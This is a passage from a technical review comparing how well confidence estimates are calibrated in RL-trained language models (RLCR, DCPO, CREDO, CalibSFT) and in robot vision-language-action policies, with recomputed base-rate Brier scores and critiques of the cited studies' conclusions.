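Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, their RLCR model scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. They see this as a typical trade-off. Their own method, DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, scored 41.6% on the same benchmark.

Two of the studies in the earlier table repeated this comparison. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE.

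| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| CalibSFT study, maths | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
| CalibSFT study, general questions | 43.9%, 0.52 | 44.0%, 0.31 | 44.0%, 0.32 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | 57.6%, 0.15 |

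All five rows use Qwen3-8B, and all three groups trained on the same collection of maths problems (Fan and colleagues used a separate collection for code). Yet RLCR's effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.2. DCPO cut ECE by about two thirds in Ma and colleagues' own experiment but slightly raised it in Fan and colleagues' maths experiment.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Ma and colleagues report two average accuracies for the same GRPO model: 60.4% when it only had to answer, and 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence, which it had not been trained to give. RLCR averaged 56.5%, which is 3.9 points below the first figure and 0.9 below the second. RLCR was more accurate than the GRPO model prompted for a confidence on three of the five benchmarks, but its average was lower because of the two AIME competitions. The 3.9-point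 gap is the relevant one for an engineer who doesn't need a stated confidence or could take it from token probabilities instead.

The AIME results are also noisy. Each year's competition has 30 questions, and Ma and colleagues sampled four responses to each, so a difference of 7.2 points is about nine responses out of 120. Their stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 questions of MATH-500, where GRPO scored 36.3%, RLCR 28.8% and DCPO 36.5%. Fan and colleagues repeated their main runs with three random seeds, and RLCR's drops of 2.4 and 2.8 points were a little under twice the combined standard error. RLCR probably does reduce accuracy in these setups, though by less than the AIME figure suggests.

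Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of that drawback. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong. Seven state a confidence of 0.9 and one states 0.8, so RLCR's rewards are −0.81 and −0.64. With the division, the response at 0.8 has an advantage of 2.65. If all eight responses to another question state 0.9 and only one is correct, the correct response also has an advantage of 2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces the reasoning in the wrong solution as strongly as it reinforces the only correct solution to the other question, because the wrong solution stated slightly lower confidence than the rest of its group. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.15 for the wrong response and 1.58 for the correct one.

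In the CalibSFT experiments, which sampled 50 responses to each training question, 61% of the responses belonged to questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. These questions have no effect on the model under ordinary GRPO, but under RLCR they do affect it, solely through differences in stated confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* removed the division and sampled 32 responses per question. The formulas in the other three papers include the division, and at least two of those papers, by Ma and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, used groups of eight. DCPO keeps the division but applies the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens, so that reward can't directly reinforce wrong reasoning. When Ma and colleagues removed this separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.26. This explanation doesn't depend on the gradients for accuracy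 and calibration opposing each other.

This explanation doesn't fit every result, because the CalibSFT study found no loss of accuracy from RLCR. That study trained its models with DAPO, a framework that can discard questions whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. If the researchers used that option, they avoided the problem. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same questions using RLCR with and without the division, over several seeds.

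Ma and colleagues also tried recalibrating the GRPO model after training and concluded that this isn't enough. Their calibrator, a small network given only token probabilities, left an average ECE of 0.27. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a full language model, given the question and the solution, and reached an ECE of 0.10 on its maths tests. Ma and colleagues' weaker result seems to be due more to their calibrator's limited input than to the limits of recalibration in general.

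### Better ways to train and report confidence

If it is hard to train a model's stated confidence without disturbing its answers, researchers can change how the model reports confidence or what it learns before reinforcement learning. Two papers from September 2026 take these approaches, and both report gains in accuracy and calibration.

Fan and colleagues argue that writing the confidence as text causes much of the trouble. A model tends to use only a few numbers, so many right and wrong answers end up with exactly the same confidence. Also, training can only reward or penalise the numbers that the model happens to write. Their method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, H and L. After the model has answered and analysed its uncertainty, CREDO looks at the logits $z_H$ and $z_L$ of these tokens and computes

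$$c = \sigma(z_H - z_L).$$

This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. Its formula is smooth, so training can adjust the confidence directly by gradient descent. The training target is halfway between the response's outcome and its group's average accuracy, as in DCPO.

CREDO also uses the confidence to decide how much the model should learn from each response. The weight is larger when the outcome and the confidence are far apart:

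$$w_i = 1 + \kappa\bigl(|y_i - c_i| - \text{group average of } |y - c|\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. A correct response with confidence 0.2 counts for more than a correct response with confidence 0.9, because the model has more to learn from a surprise.

In a run with one seed, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on maths, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. GRPO averaged 70.6% over three seeds, with an ECE of 0.199 and an AUROC of 0.78. Fan and colleagues then removed one part of CREDO at a time, again with one seed. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy to 72.1% and raised ECE to 0.122. Removing the written analysis of uncertainty lowered accuracy to 70.9% but hardly changed ECE. When they removed the calibration loss, calibration collapsed and maths accuracy also dropped.

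These results are evidence against claim 3 for this objective. They also suggest that calibration can help accuracy because a model with a good estimate of its chance of success can concentrate on the responses that contradict that estimate. The same weighting helped RLCR and DCPO less, and less consistently. However, the differences of three or four points come from one seed, which is weak evidence because the baselines varied by about one point between seeds.

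CREDO's finer scale also helps when a user wants to act only on the most reliable answers. On maths, it had 372 possible cutoffs, compared with 15 for RLCR. Accuracy on the most confident half of the maths answers was 98.6% with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with GRPO.

The CalibSFT study also uses confidence stated as a number, but it changes the model before reinforcement learning begins. In three untrained models from different developers, fewer than 5% of responses to the training questions had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Training therefore gives little feedback on low confidence values. RLCR reduced the average overconfidence but did not remove this tendency to state high confidence. The RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B was right 39.1% less often on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The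 same tendency might also explain why, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE so much less than Qwen2.5-7B's.

CalibSFT is a round of supervised training that breaks the habit first. It takes the model's own responses and replaces each stated confidence with a target, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a correct response gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The researchers then pick equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns the confidence from all of these responses but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

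Starting RLCR from this model raised maths accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2% and lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. On general questions, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7%, and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. All five calibration methods tested, including DCPO, improved both accuracy and ECE when started from this model. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on maths and 1.5 on general questions.

The accuracy gain may come from CalibSFT training the model on its own correct solutions, rather than from better confidence, since this training might make later reinforcement learning more effective. CalibSFT alone slightly lowered maths accuracy, from 59.3% to 58.5%, so any such benefit appeared only during the later training. The main comparison has no run that starts from CalibSFT and then trains only for correctness, which would separate the two explanations. The result still matters for claim 3 because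 the RLCR model that started from CalibSFT was three points more accurate on maths than the model trained only for correctness, and its ECE was about a quarter as large.

### Whether calibration carries over to other tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) reports that tasks fall into two families: those that require reasoning and those that require finding or copying information from a text. Training on stated confidence carried over within each family, and among reasoning tasks it often improved calibration while preserving or raising accuracy. When a model was trained on one family and tested on the other, both calibration and accuracy got worse.

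The paper attributes the loss of transfer between the two families to confidence scores meaning different things in each. Confidence should depend on whether the steps are sound when a model solves an equation, and on whether it found the right passage when it looks up a date in a document. Splitting confidence into these two parts restored transfer.

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) use a similar split for models that answer questions about images. Such a model can misread the picture or reason badly about what it saw, and a single right-or-wrong reward can't distinguish the two errors. They had no labels for whether the model saw the image correctly, so they estimated visual certainty from how much its output changed when they altered the image and from how widely it spread probability across possible next tokens. They report better calibration and accuracy across 13 benchmarks.

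The RLCR results only partly fit the two-family account. Training on HotpotQA, which requires finding facts in paragraphs, reduced average ECE on six other datasets, two of them maths, from 0.40 for the untrained model to 0.21. But the average could have fallen even if calibration failed to improve on one of the datasets, and HotpotQA also requires some reasoning, so it may not belong clearly to either family.

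Calibration carried over between two reasoning tasks, maths and code, in Fan and colleagues' experiments. When trained on code and tested on maths, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.34 for the GRPO model. But it was also about five percentage points less accurate (51.5% against 56.4%), a difference well beyond the variation between seeds. This was the largest loss of accuracy in the study, and testing only on the training task would not have shown it. When trained on maths and tested on code, RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO.

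It is unclear whether these results transfer to agents that use tools, such as a model that searches files, edits code and runs tests. The text models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer and answer each question in a single response. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can check the result, and the chance that one action is right can differ greatly from the chance that the whole task succeeds. If each of 20 actions has an independent 98% chance of being right and any mistake makes the task fail, the task succeeds only 67% of the time. An agent that reported 98% confidence throughout would be calibrated about its actions but overconfident about the task by 31 percentage points. If the agent can notice and undo mistakes, the task may succeed far more often than 67%, and an agent that estimated its success by multiplying the chances would be underconfident.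 RLCR's reward could still apply, with $y$ as the outcome of the whole task and $c$ as a forecast of that outcome, but each attempt would then provide only one outcome to learn from, however many actions it took.

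## Robot policies

A robot that manipulates objects takes many actions before anyone can tell whether its task has succeeded. In 2025, Zollo and Zemel made the first systematic comparison of task success and calibration in vision-language-action models (VLAs) and concluded that the two "are not in tension". A later version of their study covers more robot models and has less clear-cut results. Calculations from its main table also show that confidence measured before the robot's first action was a worse predictor of outcomes than the overall success rate would have been.

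### Reading confidence from action tokens

The experiments use LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Its tasks are grouped into suites. One task in the Spatial suite is to pick up the bowl between a plate and a ramekin. An Object task is to put a can of soup in a basket, and a Goal task is to open a drawer. The hardest suite, called 10, has longer tasks, such as putting two different items in the basket. Each suite has 10 tasks with 50 randomised starting arrangements per task, which gives 500 trials per suite.

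OpenVLA describes each small movement with seven tokens: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The network assigns a probability to every possible value of each token, and the robot uses the most probable one. The confidence is the average probability of the seven chosen values. For example, if their probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 1.00, the confidence is 0.91.

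Zollo and Zemel take this number from the first camera image, before the arm moves, because a warning is most useful before the robot has touched anything.

Tokens also represent different things in different models. UniVLA produces four abstract codes, each from a list of 16, and a decoder turns them into a movement. NORA's tokens describe a whole stretch of movement and mix all the arm's dimensions. An average token probability of 0.9 may therefore correspond to a different chance of success in each model.

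UniVLA succeeds more often than OpenVLA in every suite, but whether it is better calibrated also depends on how the token probabilities are combined into a confidence score. With the average probability, UniVLA's mean ECE over the four suites is 0.123, compared with 0.170 for OpenVLA. With the lowest probability, UniVLA's ECE is 0.336, compared with 0.220 for OpenVLA.

### From 9 settings to 22

In the 2025 version, Zollo and Zemel tested only OpenVLA, uncompressed and in two compressed forms, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits. They ran each form on three task suites, and success rates across the nine settings ranged from 71% to 88%. Settings with higher success rates had lower calibration error on all four measures they plotted.

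Most of that pattern comes from differences between the suites. All three forms of OpenVLA had their lowest success and highest ECE on Goal. Within a suite, the full and 8-bit forms differed in success by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is about the standard error of one success rate measured on 500 trials. Because the nine settings all come from one model on three suites, they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

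The later version adds three model families (MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) and the suite called 10, for a total of 22 settings. The table lists the 16 settings without compression. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, which is the Brier score of a base-rate predictor. Zollo and Zemel don't report that column; it is calculated here from their success rates.

| Model | Suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
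|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| MolmoAct | 10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| MolmoAct | Goal | 84.6% | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
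| NORA | 10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA | Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA | 10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| UniVLA | Goal | 95.8% | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| UniVLA | Object | 96.2% | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE falls with each increase in success rate. For NORA, it falls and then rises. For UniVLA, it shows no clear trend, although the success rates span only four points.

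Nearly constant confidence would produce much of this. If every group is overconfident, mean confidence equals the success rate plus ECE. For OpenVLA, that sum stays between 0.91 and 0.94 while the success rate rises from 53% to 88%. For MolmoAct, it stays between 0.95 and 0.98. So both models seem to report about the same high confidence on every suite, and their ECE seems to fall because their success rate gets closer to that confidence.

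NORA's numbers resemble the V-shaped pattern of a policy with constant confidence in the middle of its range of success rates. Confidence of around 80% in every suite would give roughly the same pattern. On Object, NORA succeeds 96% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average, and most of its ECE of 0.21 must be underconfidence.

Zollo and Zemel compared robot policies' mean confidence with their mean success. The gap generally shrank as OpenVLA and MolmoAct succeeded more often, but the trend was weaker or less consistent for UniVLA and NORA. As a control, they gave every trial the same confidence. This usually changed the Brier score little, which suggests that variation in confidence between trials contributed little to the score. Log loss changed more in several settings, probably because of a few confident failures.

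OpenVLA's confidence is nearly the same on a task suite where it succeeds 53% of the time as on one where it succeeds 88% of the time. This gives little support to Zollo and Zemel's hypothesis that imitation training makes a robot both more confident and more successful in familiar situations.

In the abstract on their study's ICML 2026 page, Zollo and Zemel no longer use the phrase about tension and say only that they examine how success relates to calibration error. The new wording fits the wider evidence better. Results from the 22 settings contradict the idea that successful robots must be badly calibrated, but they don't show that making a robot more successful generally improves its calibration.

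Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They ran every trial in one simulated benchmark, using policies fine-tuned for the same kind of task. A simulator leaves out sensor noise, delays and broken hardware. The study also covers only models that output tokens, and many recent robot policies don't.

### Worse than reporting the success rate

In all 22 settings, including the six compressed ones missing from the table, the Brier score is worse than the base-rate score, which comes from ignoring the token probabilities and always forecasting the suite's success rate. The difference is smallest for the 8-bit OpenVLA on Object (0.110 against 0.109). For UniVLA on Spatial, the Brier score is more than twice the base-rate score (0.064 against 0.027), even though UniVLA has its highest success rate there.

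The base-rate predictor has an unfair advantage because it uses the success rate of the same trials it forecasts. With 500 trials, this advantage is at most 0.0005, which is too small to reverse any of the 22 comparisons.

The token probabilities may still separate successes from failures despite this check, because a confidence score can rank trials perfectly and still have a worse Brier score than the base rate. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time and reports 0.5 before every success and 0.3 before every failure. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is 0.234, compared with 0.09 for always predicting the base rate. Recalibration that maps 0.5 to 1 and 0.3 to 0 would reduce its Brier score to 0.

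Murphy's decomposition gives a rough idea of how much recalibration could help here. Resolution equals base-rate variance plus calibration error minus the Brier score, and Zollo and Zemel report a squared version of ECE that can stand in for the calibration error. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the estimated resolution is 0.142 + 0.011 − 0.150, or about 0.004 from the unrounded values, which is only 3% of the base-rate variance. The estimate does not go much above 4% in any of the 22 settings, and chance could account for a good part of it. Randomly dividing 500 outcomes into 12 groups would produce an apparent resolution of about 2% of the base-rate variance.

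So even if this one number were perfectly recalibrated, it would probably forecast only slightly better than always predicting the base rate. It could still discriminate weakly, since a resolution of 3% is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.6. The grouping may also hide some useful variation within groups.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) also tested averaged token probabilities as a measure of confidence, but during the episode instead of before it. It tested them on three token-based models in simulation and on two real robots. AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, so the average was no better than guessing at separating failures from successes. The same probabilities were more useful when a trained network processed them as a sequence.

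### Better confidence without different actions

Zollo and Zemel propose two ways to improve the reported confidence, and neither affects the success rate. One, the prompt ensemble, averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. For OpenVLA on Spatial, it cut ECE from 0.088 to 0.052. In the 2025 experiments, it improved all 36 measurements. The gains were much smaller for the other model families, and MolmoAct's ECE on Spatial rose slightly, from 0.1126 to 0.1137.

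The rewordings often changed the movement the network would have made. On Spatial, only 13% of them led OpenVLA to exactly the same first arm movement as the original instruction, although the differences were small on average. The averaged confidence therefore comes partly from actions the robot never takes. The averaged confidence beat the base-rate Brier score in only three of the 12 settings where Zollo and Zemel report it, by at most about 0.001.

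The other method, action-wise Platt scaling, gives each of the arm's seven dimensions its own correction before averaging:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\sigma(a_d\,p_d+b_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen value in dimension $d$. One correction for all seven can't suit a gripper command that appears in nearly every demonstration and a wrist rotation that appears in few. In the 2025 version, ECE differed by up to a factor of five between dimensions. Separate corrections gave a lower ECE than a single Platt scaling, by more than 20% in some cases, with the same movements.

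### Confidence during an episode

The network receives more observations once the arm moves. Zollo and Zemel measured OpenVLA's calibration at 100 points in each episode, in three suites and with two forms of the model. In all six cases, ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the episode, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials was also usually widest around the middle.

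Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode but generally increased ECE. The averaged confidences ranked failed trials lower, though they were too high and too close together.

For the bottle-on-rack task from the Goal suite, Zollo and Zemel imagined a monitor that stops the arm if the policy's confidence falls into the lowest 10% for that stage of the task while the arm is touching or about to touch something. In one attempt, confidence fell below that threshold as the gripper took hold of the round bottle, recovered on the way to the rack, and fell again during placement. The robot failed to place the bottle securely, and the monitor could have stopped the attempt early. In other attempts, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp but the robot went on to succeed, so the monitor would have prevented a success.

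These measurements are hard to use directly because "halfway" means half of the episode's eventual length, which nobody knows while the robot is working. LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to a time limit. If one attempt succeeds at step 100 and another fails at step 300, their halfway points are steps 50 and 150. A real-time monitor would have to compare both attempts at the same step.

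### Learning the chance of success

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate predictor of success and leave the policy alone. Let $h_t$ be everything observed up to step $t$, and let $f(h_t)$ be the predicted probability that the episode will succeed. They define the sequential Brier score as

$$\text{BS}(f,t)=E_\pi\bigl[(f(h_t)-Y)^2\bigr],$$

where the subscript $\pi$ means that the episodes come from the policy $\pi$. It is the ordinary Brier score, computed separately at each step against an outcome that arrives only at the end.

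To find the best predictor, fix a history $h_t$ and let $V^\pi(h_t)=P_\pi(Y=1\mid h_t)$ be the policy's true chance of success from there. Expanding the square gives

$$E_\pi[(f-Y)^2\mid h_t]=(f-V^\pi)^2+V^\pi(1-V^\pi).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $f$, so the score is lowest when $f=V^\pi$. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, a value function predicts the probability of success. The policy's value function is therefore the best-calibrated and most informative predictor, and engineers already have methods for learning value functions.

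The direct method trains the prediction at every step towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning trains it towards the prediction at the next step, and uses the real outcome only at the end:

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-\bar f(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2+\bigl(f(h_T)-y\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\bar f$ is a copy of the predictor that stays fixed for a while, so that the target doesn't shift at every update.

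The temporal-difference method can make better use of a small number of episodes. Suppose a robot reaches the same secure grasp in 40 attempts from the left and 10 from the right, and then succeeds 80% of the time wherever it started. The direct method estimates the chance of success from the right using only those 10 outcomes, with a standard error of 13 points. The temporal-difference method can use the prediction at the grasp, which is based on all 50 outcomes and has a standard error of 6 points. But an error in the later prediction spreads to earlier steps.

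Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks they had not used to fit the predictor. The table gives results for recurrent networks, which process the episode as a sequence. One version takes the policy's internal activations as input, and the other takes its token probabilities. Each cell shows the direct method's result before the arrow and the temporal-difference method's result after it.

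| Policy and data | Activations: Brier | Activations: AUROC | Token probabilities: Brier | Token probabilities: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 → 0.218 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.206 → 0.197 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 → 0.100 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.152 → 0.107 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 → 0.163 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.158 → 0.141 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| π0, simulated | 0.172 → 0.097 | 0.65 → 0.83 | none | none |
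| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 → 0.153 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.344 → 0.192 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 → 0.215 | 0.57 → 0.68 | 0.243 → 0.228 | 0.53 → 0.57 |

(π0 produces continuous movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action, so it has no token probabilities. π0-FAST is a version that uses tokens.)

The first row is relevant to the base-rate check. OpenVLA's averaged token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.48 on these tasks, but a network that read them as a sequence reached 0.73, so the probabilities contained information about success that was lost in averaging. The network could read many steps, though, so that information may not have been available before the first move.

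Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score more reliably than it improved discrimination. In 17 comparisons on new tasks by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, it lowered the Brier score in 15 but raised AUROC in only eight. These comparisons include a simpler network that processes one step at a time, for which AUROC fell on all six datasets.

The real-robot results are more convincing because every attempt at a given task has the same recorded length, whether it succeeds or fails, so length can't be used to predict the outcome. The Franka data contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so a base-rate predictor scores 0.25. On new tasks, the direct method with activations did worse (0.288) and the temporal-difference method did better (0.215). However, the researchers chose this even split between successes and failures, and a robot in use would rarely have it.

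None of this changed how often the robots succeeded. In a further experiment, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used the predictor to choose actions. At each step, they simulated 10 actions sampled from OpenVLA, and the robot took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three new tasks, the success rate rose to 55%, a gain they report as 13% in one place and 15% in another. With a predictor trained by the direct method, the success rate was 50%. The five-point difference is about one and a half standard errors with 450 attempts per method, so the advantage over the direct method is uncertain.

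The gain over the unmodified policy is evidence that a good success estimate can improve performance. To use this method, a real robot would need a learned model that predicts what each action will do, because it can't try 10 actions and then undo nine of them.

### Confidence from familiar situations

The first stage of *VLAConf* uses the policy's internal activations to estimate how familiar the current situation is, and it needs only successful demonstrations for training. It assigns each demonstration step a random list of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict that list from the activations and the step number.

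If a situation occurs once in the demonstrations, the network can memorise its list of 64 numbers, and the squares of the predicted numbers add up to 64. If it occurs 16 times with 16 different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero in most places, so the squares add up to about 64/16 = 4. A high total therefore indicates a rare situation. The second stage takes the mean or the maximum of these totals over the episode so far and uses Platt scaling to turn it into a probability of success.

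The assumption is that a robot is more likely to succeed in a familiar situation. This assumption can be wrong, for instance when an unusual grasp works well, but Platt scaling on real outcomes at least checks it on average. The success rate doesn't change because the policy stays frozen.

The researchers tested this on π0.5, a flow-matching policy that succeeded in about 91% of simulated trials. These are the average results halfway through the episode:

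| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictor on the activations | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| *VLAConf* | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

Someone who ranked these methods by ECE would choose the constant, the only one that can't help to identify failing attempts.

The halfway measurement may make the method in *VLAConf* look better than it is. *VLAConf* describes the measurement as retrospective, at fixed stages of progress, and defines progress in successful attempts relative to the time of success. Halfway through a long failure is therefore a later step than halfway through a quick success. The method receives the step number as an input, and it takes the maximum over more steps in the longer attempt. Both could reveal the outcome without any information about the robot's situation. For a version of OpenVLA on the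 Goal suite, the Brier score fell from 0.089 before the first move to 0.007 halfway, which is close to perfect prediction and hard to attribute to familiarity alone.

The scores from before the first move don't have this problem, and they are much less impressive. Averaged over three suites, π0.5 had a Brier score of 0.082 with this method, while its success rates imply a base-rate score of 0.079. For the version of OpenVLA, the scores were 0.161 and 0.163. So richer inputs didn't clearly beat the base rate either. When a policy has been trained on the same tasks it is tested on, the first image may contain little information about which attempts will fail.

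On a real Franka arm, *VLAConf* covered 151 attempts at three tasks. The base-rate column is again arithmetic from the reported successes.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

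The researchers conclude that the confidence remains informative on physical robots. These scores don't establish that, because predicting the base rate scores better on two tasks and about equally well on the third. However, the samples are small, and poor calibration could hide some useful discrimination, as it could for the token probabilities. An AUROC for each task would help settle the question.

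### Failure detectors and requests for help

Many uses of confidence only require deciding whether to stop or continue, and a detector can do this well without producing a probability. One version of the detector SAFE adds up its scores over time. The total can exceed 1, so Francis-Meretzki and colleagues couldn't compute a Brier score for it. On new tasks with the real WidowX arm, it still had an AUROC of 0.83, the highest of any method they tested there, including their own.

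Engineers use conformal prediction to turn a failure score into a stopping rule. They record how high the score rose at each step of a set of successful attempts, then set a threshold that a new successful attempt will stay below throughout with a chosen probability. If that probability is 90%, at most about one in ten successful attempts triggers a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the rule catches. It also doesn't require calibrated scores, because the threshold is set on whatever scale the scores use.

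A stopping rule can lower the success rate, even though the confidence estimator alone can't. If a robot would succeed in 80 of 100 attempts and the rule stops 10% of those 80, the robot succeeds in only 72. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be and whether a person can take over. The loss comes from acting on imperfect predictions, so an estimator that better distinguishes successes from failures would reduce it without any change to the policy.

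Help from a stronger policy can raise a robot's success rate. In simulation, *VLAConf* briefly handed control to a stronger policy in the 10% of attempts with the highest predicted risk. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when 9% of attempts were chosen at random. Extending help to more attempts didn't raise success further. It was 92.0% when 30% of attempts got help and 92.3% when all did, although these differences are within the range of chance for 300 attempts. The researchers ranked attempts using complete recordings, so a robot in use couldn't have made exactly the same selection.

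*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses diffusion policies, which also produce continuous actions. The system samples several possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses the outcome that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Such a model can be confidently wrong, so the system uses conformal prediction to produce a set of acceptable options instead of a single choice.

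If the set contains one action, the robot takes it. If it contains several, the robot asks the user a question, such as which hole the block should go in. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide the arm. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated selection when instructions were ambiguous, and they tested the system in simulation and on hardware. Their guarantee is about how often the set contains a correct option, which is a different property from calibration.

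### When the policy improves

A success estimator predicts how often the policy whose attempts it learned from will succeed. The value function $V^\pi$ is the chance of success if $\pi$ continues to control the robot, so a better policy has a different value function. Suppose an estimator correctly gives 0.75 for putting a bottle on a rack, and engineers then improve the policy until it succeeds 90% of the time. If the estimator still gives 0.75, ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. The error arises only because nobody has refitted the estimator, although on a graph it would look like a conflict between performance and calibration.

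The same applies when a robot uses the estimator to choose its actions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues fitted their estimator to attempts by the original OpenVLA, and the guided robot succeeded more often than the original did. The estimator's predictions for the guided robot should therefore be too low on average, unless someone refits it to new attempts.

Retraining the policy can also change its internal activations, so an estimator that reads them may need more than a new Platt scaling. *VLAConf* avoids this issue by keeping the policy frozen, but it still fits a separate Platt scaling for each suite, including the suites that test distribution shift. In the π0.5 comparison, each fit used 50 labelled attempts, only about five of them failures. The researchers chose those 50 to match the full set's failure rate, which engineers couldn't do for a new environment.

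A change of environment can degrade a predictor more than a change of policy does. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the predictor they had fitted to OpenVLA in LIBERO on the real WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues improve the policy during use by training a small correction to its actions from the moments when a person guided the arm. Each round of training makes the robot more capable and changes the actions it proposes. The conformal threshold came from the earlier policy's proposals, so its guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the updated policy. Keeping the guarantee would require new calibration data after each round.

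## How to test the relationship across environments

Zollo and Zemel's 22 robot settings mix two comparisons. One follows a single robot model from easier task suites to harder ones, and the other compares several models on the same suite. We can separate them by regrouping the published success rates and ECEs. We calculated the correlations below ourselves from the paper's rounded figures, so they are worth recomputing before anyone relies on them.

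### Easier tasks and better policies

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all 22 settings, the correlation between success rate and ECE is −0.33, so settings with higher success rates tended to have somewhat lower ECE. The table shows two ways of splitting the 16 settings without compression.

| One model across four suites | Correlation | One suite across four models | Correlation |
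|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | −1.0 | Spatial | +0.8 |
| MolmoAct | −1.0 | Object | +0.6 |
| NORA | +0.4 | Goal | −0.8 |
| UniVLA | +0.2 | 10 | −1.0 |

The left half is about whether a model is better calibrated on easier tasks, while the right half is about whether more successful policies are better calibrated on the same tasks. These are separate claims, and the second did not hold for UniVLA on Spatial, where it was the most successful model but had the highest ECE.

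None of these eight correlations proves anything by itself. Four points have 24 possible orders, and two of them give a perfect rank correlation, so chance produces +1 or −1 one time in 12.

The correlation also depends on the choice of score. Here are the correlations across the four models again, for three scores where lower is better. A positive value means that more successful models tended to score worse.

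| Suite | ECE | Brier score | Brier score ÷ base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
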